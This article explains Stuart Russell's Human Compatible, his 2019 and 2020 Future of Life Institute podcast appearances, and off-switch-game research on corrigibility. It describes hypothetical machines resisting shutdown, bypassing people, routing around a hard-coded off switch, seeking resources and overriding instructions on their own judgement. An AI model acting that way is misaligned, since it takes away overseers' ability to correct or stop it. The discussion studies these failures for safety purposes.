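# Stuart Russell and Human Compatible on the Future of Life Institute podcast, 2019 to 2020

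## The podcast, the book and the two conversations

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that researchers have designed AI around the wrong aim, and that this error becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable. He made this argument twice on the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast. In October 2019 he spoke alone with the host, Lucas Perry. In June 2020 he appeared with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubted that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

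### The institute and its ties to Russell

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three scientists founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014 (Wikipedia, *Future of Life Institute*). The institute describes itself as a nonprofit that works through grants, education and advocacy with governments to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change (Future of Life Institute, 2020). Its podcast on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, ran from 2018 to 2020 and reached 29 episodes by the institute's count.

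Russell was almost certainly on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board when both podcast episodes came out. The institute named him as a member in 2015, in an announcement that survives as Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, and Wikipedia still listed him in March 2022. The board was active between those dates, and the institute welcomed the astronomer Sandra Faber to it in the *FLI December 2019 Newsletter* (2020).

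The institute had also backed the research behind the book. Its grant record, the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, lists a recommended $342,727 for a project under Russell. The project's technical core was an early version of the model he defends in *Human Compatible*. The recommended amount was about a twentieth of the $6.5 million that the institute awarded to 37 researchers in its first round. In 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy gave a much larger sum, over $5.5 million, to set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell's leadership.

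Perry didn't mention the board seat or the grant when he introduced Russell in either episode. They don't affect whether the arguments are sound, but they help explain the tone of the 2019 interview, in which Perry was sympathetic and mostly helped Russell lay out his position.

Perry introduced Russell as the author, with Peter Norvig, of the standard university textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and as an adviser to the United Nations on arms control. Russell later gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, according to the Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*. He told Pinker that he bore some responsibility for the approach to AI he now rejects, since the first three editions of his textbook presented AI that way.

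Pinker studies visual cognition, language and social relations, and his ten books include *The Language Instinct* and *Enlightenment Now*. In the late 1980s and 1990s, he and several colleagues argued that the neural networks of the day could not even form the past tense of a verb without some way of handling symbols.

### What Russell proposes in the book

*Human Compatible* has ten chapters in three parts. Chapters 1 to 3 trace the idea of intelligence in people and machines, chapters 4 to 6 discuss the problems that intelligent machines create, and chapters 7 to 10 set out another way to design them. Russell bases that design on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He had been working with these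 ideas for some years. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, had already described Russell's idea for a robot whose sole purpose is to make a person happy, and which does not know what she wants but can find out by observing her.

Russell wants to replace the design he calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He told Perry on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that the same approach was common in much of twentieth-century thought. Economists maximise utility or profit, control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise expected loss, and in each case somebody supplies the objective from outside.

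Russell uses a request for coffee to show what a stated objective leaves out. Someone who asks for coffee means that, on the whole, she would rather have coffee than not, and another person understands without being told that they shouldn't kill for it, empty her bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert to get it. A machine on the standard model has only the objective "fetch the coffee", so it gives no weight to consequences that nobody wrote into the objective. Russell would instead have the machine treat the request as evidence about a much larger set of wishes. Such a machine would offer tea if a petrol station in the desert had run out of coffee.

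Russell called his own model "strictly more general", meaning that it includes the standard model as the special case in which no uncertainty about the objective remains. A machine on the standard model in effect assigns probability 1 to a single objective, while Russell's machine spreads its probability over many possible objectives. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to ask permission, because whichever plan scores best is right by definition. If the machine is uncertain, a person's answer can change which plan is best, so asking is useful. Russell extends this reasoning to a machine that lets a person switch it off, a case he and his Berkeley colleagues have analysed as the off-switch game.

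Russell uses "preferences" in a technical sense, to mean how a person would rank all possible futures, including things she has never considered. His example is the durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. He had never tried one, so he did not know his own preference. This is why he thinks it is impossible to write down the right objective in advance, and why he warned Perry that the phrase "value alignment" can mislead. He does not want to build machines whose values are copies of human ones.

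Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from how they behave, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, models the person and the machine together as two players. The person knows what they want, written θ, while the machine starts with only a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on θ and on what they both do, so the machine does best by learning about θ while it helps.

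Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors published this model in 2016, and Kumar lists two results from it. Under reasonable assumptions, all the machine needs to retain from observing the person is its current probabilities over her objective. The person's best strategy also differs from the "optimal" demonstrations that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes, because she can gain by teaching the machine as well as by doing the task. The podcast had covered the model before Russell's appearance, in a January 2019 episode with Hadfield-Menell listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Our content* archive.

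The term "assistance game" does not appear in the 2019 or 2020 transcript. Perry used the older name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, when he summarised the book. In 2019 Russell spoke of a "coupled system" made up of a machine and the person it is meant to benefit. The nearest precedent he could think of was economists' study of how an employer gets useful work from an employee who would rather be at home watching football. He knew of no precedent in which the party supposedly in charge was the less intelligent one.

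### The interview of October 2019

The interview came out on 8 October 2019, the same day as the book, and lasts a little over an hour. Russell began by explaining how he came to write the book. The first edition of his textbook, which he dated to 1994, had a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded, and he described its answer as equivocal. He concluded only around 2013 that the field had set up its whole problem wrongly. He said a wrong objective does limited harm while machines are weak, because people can reset the machine and try again. If the machine is more intelligent than its makers, he said, the situation is like a chess match that humanity would lose.

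About thirteen minutes in, Perry asked about tool AI, the proposal to build systems for specific purposes instead of general-purpose agents. Russell rejected it on two grounds. First, narrow projects can produce general techniques. In his telling, Yann LeCun, then at AT&T, developed convolutional neural networks to read cheques, and that work led to deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on data. Second, many tools are already agents. A Go program perceives a board and chooses moves, and a useful household robot would have to perceive a home and choose actions in it. The cheque reader is weak support for his conclusion, because it shows that work on tools may not stay narrow, not that a narrow tool is dangerous. The point about agents is stronger, because it concerns the products that people will want to buy. Eight months later, Pinker was still recommending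 tools that solve specific problems.

The most technical stretch lasted about ten minutes and dealt with people who do not act rationally. Perry raised the work of Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had shown that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences without some assumption about how rational the person is. Russell gave the extreme example that it is logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game, but was so bad at it that he kept finding the best moves. Russell thought that such a reading makes the word "preference" meaningless. It would also make no sense to say that a player wanted to win if he resigned every time he could checkmate in one move. Russell proposed to start from "minimal rationality", the assumption that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, and to work from there to harder decisions. This concedes Armstrong's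 formal point, because minimal rationality is itself an assumption that cannot be derived from observed behaviour. Russell saw the remaining difference as one of emphasis. The logical possibility did not worry him, because people infer one another's preferences reasonably well every day.

The conversation then turned to what is at stake if people build superintelligence, a machine that makes better decisions than they do across nearly all real-world matters. Russell thought that such machines, if they stayed beneficial, could give everyone on Earth a good Western standard of living, which he equated with a tenfold rise in world output. He was also clearer about the limits of his proposal than summaries of the book tend to be. The proposal addresses control, but it does not stop someone from building a machine without the safeguards. He compared this problem to malware but thought it much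 worse, and he had no good solution. The proposal also does not prevent what he called enfeeblement, in which people hand the running of civilisation to machines and no longer bother to learn how it works. He favoured regulation, starting with a ban on AI systems that pass themselves off as human, but did not yet know what rules for safe AI should contain.

Perry closed by asking how the book differed from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Life 3.0*, by Tegmark, the institute's co-founder. Russell answered that he explains more about how AI works and offers a solution to at least one of its big failure modes. He added that his group had worked on inverse reinforcement learning for about twenty years and had not invented it for this purpose.

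### The conversation with Pinker in June 2020

The Future of Life Institute's list of Perry's episodes for 2020 includes one with Russell, his conversation with Pinker. CHAI's *Stuart Russell’s Recent Media Appearances* notes two more episodes that year with his colleagues at the Berkeley centre as guests. Russell next appears in the Future of Life Institute's archive on 25 February 2021, in a discussion of drone swarms.

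The Pinker episode came out on 15 June 2020, and Metacast's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020) lists its length as 1 hour 53 minutes. The published text, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), has a note that it was edited for style and clarity, so quotations from the debate may be tidier than what the two men said. The 2019 transcript has no such note and keeps its slips of speech and spelling.

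Perry first asked whether superintelligence threatens humanity at 1:09:38. His guests, Pinker and Russell, agreed for most of the hour before that. Pinker traced AI to Thomas Hobbes, who had called reasoning a kind of reckoning, and to David Hume and Gottfried Leibniz. Russell went back further, to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not ends, and followed that idea through the mathematics of probability and utility into modern AI. Both scorned the idea that deep learning alone would produce general intelligence.

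Pinker cited Hume's view that reason cannot set its own goals, and said that what an agent wants is logically independent of how it gets it. Russell agrees. But Pinker concludes from this that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, while Russell concludes that it may pursue a badly chosen objective with great skill.

Russell also raised a problem for his own approach. The classical theory of rational choice takes an agent's preferences as given and requires only that they be consistent, yet people are not born with the preferences they hold as adults. He thought any sound account of beneficial machines would have to deal with this.

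Pinker and Russell's first serious disagreement was about autonomous weapons. Pinker wanted to compare them with ordinary weapons, which already cause enormous destruction. Russell objected that weapons that need no human supervisor can be launched by the million.

The argument over existential risk takes up about 42 minutes, a little more than a third of the episode. Pinker, a declared sceptic, spoke first and at length. Russell replied by replacing the word "intelligent" with "superoptimizer", meaning a very capable machine that pursues whatever objective it is given. He thought Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish". Most of the remaining argument was about whether anyone would build such a machine, and whether a longer list of goals would make it safe.

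Russell spent only a few sentences on his own proposal, near the end. He described a machine that "knows that it doesn't know what the real objectives are", and immediately added that it could fail by changing people's preferences instead of serving them. Pinker did not take up the proposal. Russell did not go through the mathematics behind it in either conversation, though he and his colleagues had set it out in their papers.

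## Why a machine unsure of human wishes would accept being switched off

In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 interview, Russell claimed that the uncertainty that makes a machine ask permission would also make it let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Russell's machine would treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence about her preferences. If she is preventing something she would dislike, the shutdown serves the machine's own objective.

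Russell and three Berkeley colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, had already worked out the mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which reduced the problem to a single decision.

### The off-switch game

The game has one person, one machine and one action that the machine might take. The action is worth some amount U to the person. She knows U but can't write it down for the machine, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The machine moves first and has three choices:

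- It can act at once, bypassing the person. Both players then receive U.
- It can switch itself off. Both receive 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. If the person lets it proceed, both receive U, and if she switches it off, both receive 0.

A rational person lets the machine proceed when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting for her decision yields U in the first case and 0 in the second. On average, this is at least as good as always acting or always switching itself off, which is the first part of the theorem. The second part is that deferring to her is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

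Suppose a machine proposes to rebook someone's flight, and every value of U between −40 and +60 is equally likely. Acting at once is worth 10 on average. A rational person would stop the rebooking in the 40% of cases where it harms her and allow it in the other 60%, where it is worth 30 on average. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than acting at once because she prevents the harm, a 40% chance of losing 20 on average.

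Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the stakes. She then allows a fraction 1 − e of the good rebookings and a fraction e of the bad ones, so waiting is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the general formula. Once e passes 8/26, about 31%, the machine does better by ignoring her.

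| The machine's choice | Person never errs | Errs 20% of the time | Errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for the person | 18 | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 31% threshold depends on how uncertain the machine is. If the possible values run only from −10 to +30, acting is still worth 10, but waiting for a rational person adds just 1.25, so acting is better if the person errs more than 10% of the time. If the values run from 0 to 20, the machine is sure that the rebooking is no worse than staying off. Waiting then adds nothing even with a perfect person, and any chance of error makes acting better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the limiting case, that a machine certain of U has no reason to defer unless the person is perfectly rational. For example, they argued that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone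 should not give the toddler an off switch.

Their own model of human error is kinder than a flat error rate, because they assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action proceed, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow U. The second is the loss the machine would expect if it were switched off at random. If her decisions carry no information about U, the first term is zero and the machine never gains by waiting.

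Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the machine more likely to wait but worse at picking useful actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

The result also does not guarantee obedience. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell later showed that a machine acting on an imperfect person's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. So Russell's machine accepts shutdown when it expects the person's judgement to improve the outcome, rather than whenever someone orders it.

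### Can behaviour reveal what people want?

To interpret the person's choice correctly, the machine in this game needs some view of how her choices relate to her preferences. The objection Perry raised here comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which describes a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so even complete knowledge of how someone behaves rules out no reward function.

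Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity, preferring the simplest explanation, fails here because some absurd explanations are very simple. A person might want nothing and just happen to behave as she does, want at each moment exactly what she is doing, or want the opposite and always pick what she likes least. They argued that each of these takes a shorter computer program to describe than a sensible account of a person with ordinary biases. Reversing both the wants and the planning in the sensible account also produces an explanation that is about as simple. They concluded that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about people that no amount of observation can supply.

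Russell's example of these mirror images is an imaginary Kasparov who wants to lose every game but is hopeless at losing. Russell traced the idea to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who called the problem radical interpretation. His answer, minimal rationality, starts from easy choices. If someone is offered a lump of coal or $1,000 and takes the money, he said, it would be "daft" to conclude that she prefers coal but is too stupid to choose it.

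Russell's other example shows that harder choices need more than this. The Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against the program AlphaGo, and a machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. To avoid that mistake, it needs an account of what he could not calculate. Russell thought psychologists would have to provide this, along with accounts of short-sightedness, weakness of will and bad temper. Commitments also make behavior harder to interpret. Russell was answering Perry's questions instead of trading stocks on his phone because he had agreed to do the podcast, and an observer who didn't know this could misread his priorities.

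Armstrong and Mindermann observed that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that people share the necessary assumptions. But the assumption of minimal rationality is most reliable for obvious choices, where people need the least help. In the flight example, the machine's estimate of e is an assumption of the same kind. If it is too high, the machine will override a competent person and treat her protests as errors.

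### A faulty model, or a person who knows less

The theorem also assumes that the machine's model of human preferences includes the true ones. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when a programmer gets that model wrong. In his game, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct and can advise the machine. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty machine therefore values the risky action at 2 or more in every case, and no advice can change its choice. The disaster occurs in 5% of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5 per game, more than the game can yield even when everything goes well. Adding an ordinary shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty machine also ranks shutdown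 below carrying on.

Carey then hard-coded the machine to obey the shutdown command. This made the game worth playing again, with an expected value of 0.9, until he added a route around the point where the command worked, which the faulty machine took. He chose the numbers to illustrate the point, so they don't indicate how often such errors would occur. The argument is still persuasive, because people need an off switch most when everything else has gone wrong, and that can include the machine's model of their preferences. Carey preferred a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the whole model being right.

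Two papers from 2025 keep Russell's framework but do not rely on uncertainty alone to make a machine respond safely to the off switch. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon re-proved the deference results for machines that learn preferences from data, but gave the shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no benefit from finishing a task could outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a small set of separate safety objectives to the machine for the same purpose.

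Russell's own group found a different limit. In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, drops that assumption and finds that the machine's best strategy can involve bypassing even a perfectly rational person. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that will delete files on a person's computer. Only the person knows which version of the operating system she runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

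| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code does harm on average, and to approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. Running old code can lose at most 1, and the person now knows that any request concerns new code.

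Garber and colleagues proved that three obvious remedies can sometimes make the assistant defer less often: giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, and letting the two communicate through a limited channel. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision, but passing everything on becomes harder as machines come to know more than people can absorb. In the file example, bypassing the person benefits her, but from outside she may be unable to tell a machine that bypasses her for her own good from one with Carey's sign error.

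An assistant can also leave a person without control without intending to bypass her. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) studied a robot that helps someone build one of two block structures. The robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the person's moves as if she were building alone. If the robot began more than two-thirds confident in the wrong structure, nothing she did could stop it from finishing that structure. They solved this for a limited class of tasks by having the robot interpret her moves as deliberate hints.

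### From the model to working assistants

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings, because planning under uncertainty about a person's goals takes an enormous amount of computation. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), again with Russell as a co-author, built an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft that helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because it lost points when it placed a block on a wrong guess. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict both the goal and the person's next move, then searches ahead using those predictions.

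With a simulated person, AssistanceZero cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. It built 26% of the house itself, compared with about 3% for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert. Sixteen real participants then worked with both assistants and rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one misplaced block, it would sometimes break other misplaced blocks by itself. These results are good evidence that the approach can produce useful assistants, but they aren't evidence about shutdown because the game has no off switch.

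Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train language models this way, by treating each message in a conversation as a move in the game. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the model to existing language models without further training. Their system lists possible interpretations of a request, simulates the user's answer to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble. On a household planning test with users simulated by another language model, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The result supports the half of Russell's claim about asking permission, although the system often acted first when users could easily correct a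 mistake afterwards.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026), which Russell also co-authored, gave the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for assistance games played over many rounds. With these methods, the person and the assistant earn, over time, at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. (The exact share is 1 − 1/e, where e is the constant 2.718, not the error rate used above.) The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, so it applies more to an ideal partnership than to an ordinary user.

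### The problems Russell left open

All of these results concern one machine and one person, the case that Russell called relatively straightforward. With many people, the machine has to weigh their preferences against each other, and each of them may gain by misleading it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, pointed out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply here. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found a partial way around them. If people must earn a large enough share of the reward through their own work, they lose more than they gain by lying, and their work reveals what they want. This would not help much if machines did most of the work. Russell co-wrote both papers.

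The machine might also change what people want. Russell told Perry that social media algorithms already do this, pushing users towards extremes where their clicks are easier to predict. In the off-switch game, the person's preferences are fixed before the machine moves, so the machine can't change them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences vary from round to round, but their guarantee holds only if the assistant's earlier actions don't affect those preferences.

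Russell called for an international response to misuse, including policing. Some people argue that a beneficial superintelligence would stop anyone from building a machine without safeguards, but this did not reassure him.

Russell's remaining worry was enfeeblement, the loss of human skills as machines take over. He estimated that about 100 billion people have ever lived and that each spent roughly ten years learning, which adds up to a trillion person-years of effort to keep civilisation going. Once machines can store and use that knowledge, people have much less reason to learn it. He said a good machine should refuse some requests, as a parent eventually tells a child to tie her own shoelaces. But people might overrule it, because the easy option is always tempting. This is hard to reconcile with the off-switch game, because a machine that refuses to tie the shoelaces is putting its estimate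 of someone's long-term preferences above her instruction, and a machine could use the same reasoning to ignore a shutdown command.

Perry suggested that laws on AI might become unnecessary, and human government even unethical, once machines had learned what people want. Russell disagreed, because people also value making their own decisions. He said machines might cut crime and raise output, but a government run by them would be better "only in a narrow sense". If designers gave autonomy too little weight, people might lose it so gradually that they wouldn't notice.

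Russell proposed modest rules, partly to get the software industry used to regulation. He wanted a near-universal ban on AI systems that impersonate people, extending a California law that mainly covered attempts to influence votes. People owe one another politeness and respect, he argued, and a machine that passes as human gets them by fraud. He also favoured the rule in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, against letting an algorithm alone make decisions with significant legal effects. A person should take part in any such decision, and anyone affected should be able to ask for reasons and appeal. He also suggested professional codes of conduct, technical standards and safety checks before anyone puts an AI system on the internet, much as an app store checks software before offering it.

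## The thought experiments over which Pinker and Russell disagreed

Russell's proposed rules, such as the ban on impersonating people, would be worth having even if AI could never threaten human survival. Pinker also wanted ordinary safety engineering for AI, but in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 debate he disputed Russell's larger claim that machines with the wrong objective could escape human control. Pinker gave most of his reasons in one long speech, and Russell answered the last of them first, so arguments and their replies are rarely next to each other in the transcript.

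### Is there a scale of intelligence to extend?

Pinker found the idea of superintelligence obscure. In many discussions, he said, you could replace the word with "magic" or "miracle" and the sentence would read the same. He said people imagine a machine that cures cancer or ends war in the Middle East without explaining what its intelligence would consist of. He didn't think anyone could compare a squirrel or an octopus with a human and then imagine "even more of that".

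Russell agreed that there is no single scale, but said his argument didn't need one. Chimpanzees beat people at some tasks, such as memorising 20-digit numbers, and still "don't have much of a chance against the humans". He had already used the comparison in *Human Compatible* to answer the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who also rejected a single scale. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell wrote that on Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless, which would not make chimpanzees any safer from humans. He was also answering Pinker by name before their joint episode came out, according to the notes for a podcast that Skeptic magazine released on 2 June 2020.

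He began his fuller reply with the game of Go, where machines already made better decisions than any person. He listed what makes Go easier than the real world.

| | Go | The real world |
|---|---|---|
| What the player sees | The whole board | Only part of what matters |
| Rules | Known from the start | Many to learn along the way |
| Possible actions | About 200 legal moves at a time | About 600 muscles, each usable some 10 times a second |
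| Length | About 200 moves | Plans lasting years, or trillions of muscle movements |

The last figure is about right, since 6,000 muscle movements a second add up to a trillion in a little over five years. Russell said that AI researchers try to remove one of these restrictions for a whole class of problems, rather than moving from Go to a slightly different board game. If they removed all the restrictions and kept the quality of the decisions, a general or a chief executive facing such a machine would be as baffled as a Go champion is now.

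This answers Pinker's complaint that nobody says what superintelligence would consist of. It doesn't show that researchers can remove every restriction, and Russell called the result "conceivable", not necessarily plausible. Near the end, Pinker returned to the point and said that human reactions are chaotic and that a machine would have to learn about the physical world from experiments it couldn't hurry. The complexity that stops engineers from foreseeing every failure would therefore limit the machine too. Russell accepted part of this, calling it "complete nonsense" that a system could predict someone's exact words a century ahead. But a machine doesn't need to predict everything to defeat its opponents, who face the same chaos.

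### Would a clever machine seek power?

Pinker thought people confused intelligence with dominance when they feared that a machine smarter than humans would treat humanity as humans treated the dodo, or as the conquistadors treated indigenous peoples. He argued that the two go together in humans because natural selection favored success in competing for resources and mates, and that engineers have no reason to build a drive to dominate into a machine.

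He also rejected the argument that any intelligent system must protect itself to achieve its goal. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet. A honeybee dies when it stings, because evolution has shaped it to protect the colony.

Russell said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed in a will to dominate. He cited Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued that the danger comes from means rather than ends. Whatever finite list of goals a superoptimizer has, more computing power and other resources will help it achieve them, so it will try to get more.

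Russell didn't reply to the iPhone or bee examples, but neither is a counterexample to Omohundro's argument. A phone doesn't compare plans, so it can't discover that staying dry would help it. The bee gives up its life for its goal, and a superoptimizer would do the same if that served its objective. Pinker's examples refute the claim that every intelligent system will always protect itself, but not the weaker claim that staying switched on and gathering resources are useful for most goals.

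Pinker made a better point when he objected that Russell's analogies assume machines and people will compete. Chimpanzees and humans are rivals, and so were the Iraqi and American armies in the first Gulf War, which Russell had mentioned to show how slower decision-makers lose. Machines and people might compete, according to Omohundro's argument, because both need resources, but this reason is strong only if the machine has an open-ended task and is free to act. A machine with a small task that has a clear end gains little from a second data centre. Neither man discussed how strong the incentive would be in practice.

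### Would a machine that ruins the world be intelligent?

Pinker thought the more common fear was collateral damage. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In other examples, one machine gives everyone tumours to test cancer cures, and another floods a town because its only goal is to keep the water behind a dam at the right level.

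Pinker called these stories self-refuting because they need designers foolish enough to give an untested system control of the planet's infrastructure, and a supposedly intelligent machine foolish enough to pursue one goal whatever else happens. He argued that even a car is designed to do more than get from A to B as fast as possible, which is why it has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He quoted Russell's own remark that engineers don't speak of building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building bridges means.

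Two critical reviews of *Human Compatible* had made much the same case in October 2019. In *Nature*, David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, was not persuaded that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Russell had imagined a machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, and Leslie did not consider such a machine intelligent. In *The New York Times*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that a machine could surpass the flexibility of human intelligence and still keep a computer's speed and precision. She also argued that general intelligence requires common sense and values, which would restrain the machine.

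Pinker's version is harder to defend than Mitchell's. He had argued from Hume that intelligence and goals are independent, and if they are, a clever machine might not care about the town below the dam. Mitchell avoids this difficulty because she thinks values are part of general intelligence. A clever machine might understand that its makers didn't want the town flooded. But on the standard model, this knowledge wouldn't change what the machine does, because its objective contains only the water level.

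Russell called the paperclip story a thought experiment about how badly people judge the consequences of innocent-looking goals, and accused Pinker of attacking straw men. Pinker replied that he had taken the cancer example from Russell's book. He agreed that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but thought such a system would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

### What happens to the things left off the list

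Russell's main reply was that the number of goals doesn't matter. Once designers have decided how to trade several goals against one another, the machine can rank any two futures, and it behaves as if it had a single goal. He said any list of goals will always be incomplete. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, for example, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He added that "under fairly general algebraic conditions" a machine will push anything left off the list to extreme values, because that helps it do better on the goals that are listed.

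He didn't give the mathematics, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, two researchers at his Berkeley centre, worked out a version of it in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The machine's objective includes only some of the features.

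Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its minimum. The proof is short. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the machine wouldn't have settled, because it could lower that feature slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in its objective, and score higher.

That outcome may be harmless if the floor isn't very low. The second theorem gives the condition for disaster. If a missing feature can fall far enough, continued optimisation will bring the person's well-being down to or below any level u, however bad, whichever features the designers listed. This result holds exactly when, for every u, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as u is compact. Compactness here roughly means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse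 than u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the problem with a system that ranks posts. The designers want ad revenue, good engagement, varied content and a healthy community, and they add the four values together. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can't total more than 100. The best result is 5 for each, or 20 in all. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the machine raises both to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. With one value in the objective, the total would be 10, and with three it would be 17.3. So in this case Pinker is right that a longer list helps.

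It helps much less when an omitted feature can become terrible. Suppose that changing a feature of a town by s units is worth 1 − e^(−s) to its residents, and that every unit gained in one feature is lost from another. A gain can never be worth more than 1, while each further unit lost does more harm than the last. The table shows the change in the residents' total well-being after a machine has reduced one omitted feature to its minimum and divided the units gained among the features on its list.

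| How far the omitted thing can fall | 1 goal on the list | 1,000 goals on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| 3 units | −18.1 | −16.1 |
| 5 units | −146.4 | −142.4 |

Adding 999 goals removes about a third of the loss when the floor is shallow, but less than 3% when it is deep. Pinker's car is reasonably safe because the things its designers forgot can't get very bad, and because people can take it off the road. Russell was worried about machines powerful enough to lower the floor, so that the things their designers forgot could get much worse.

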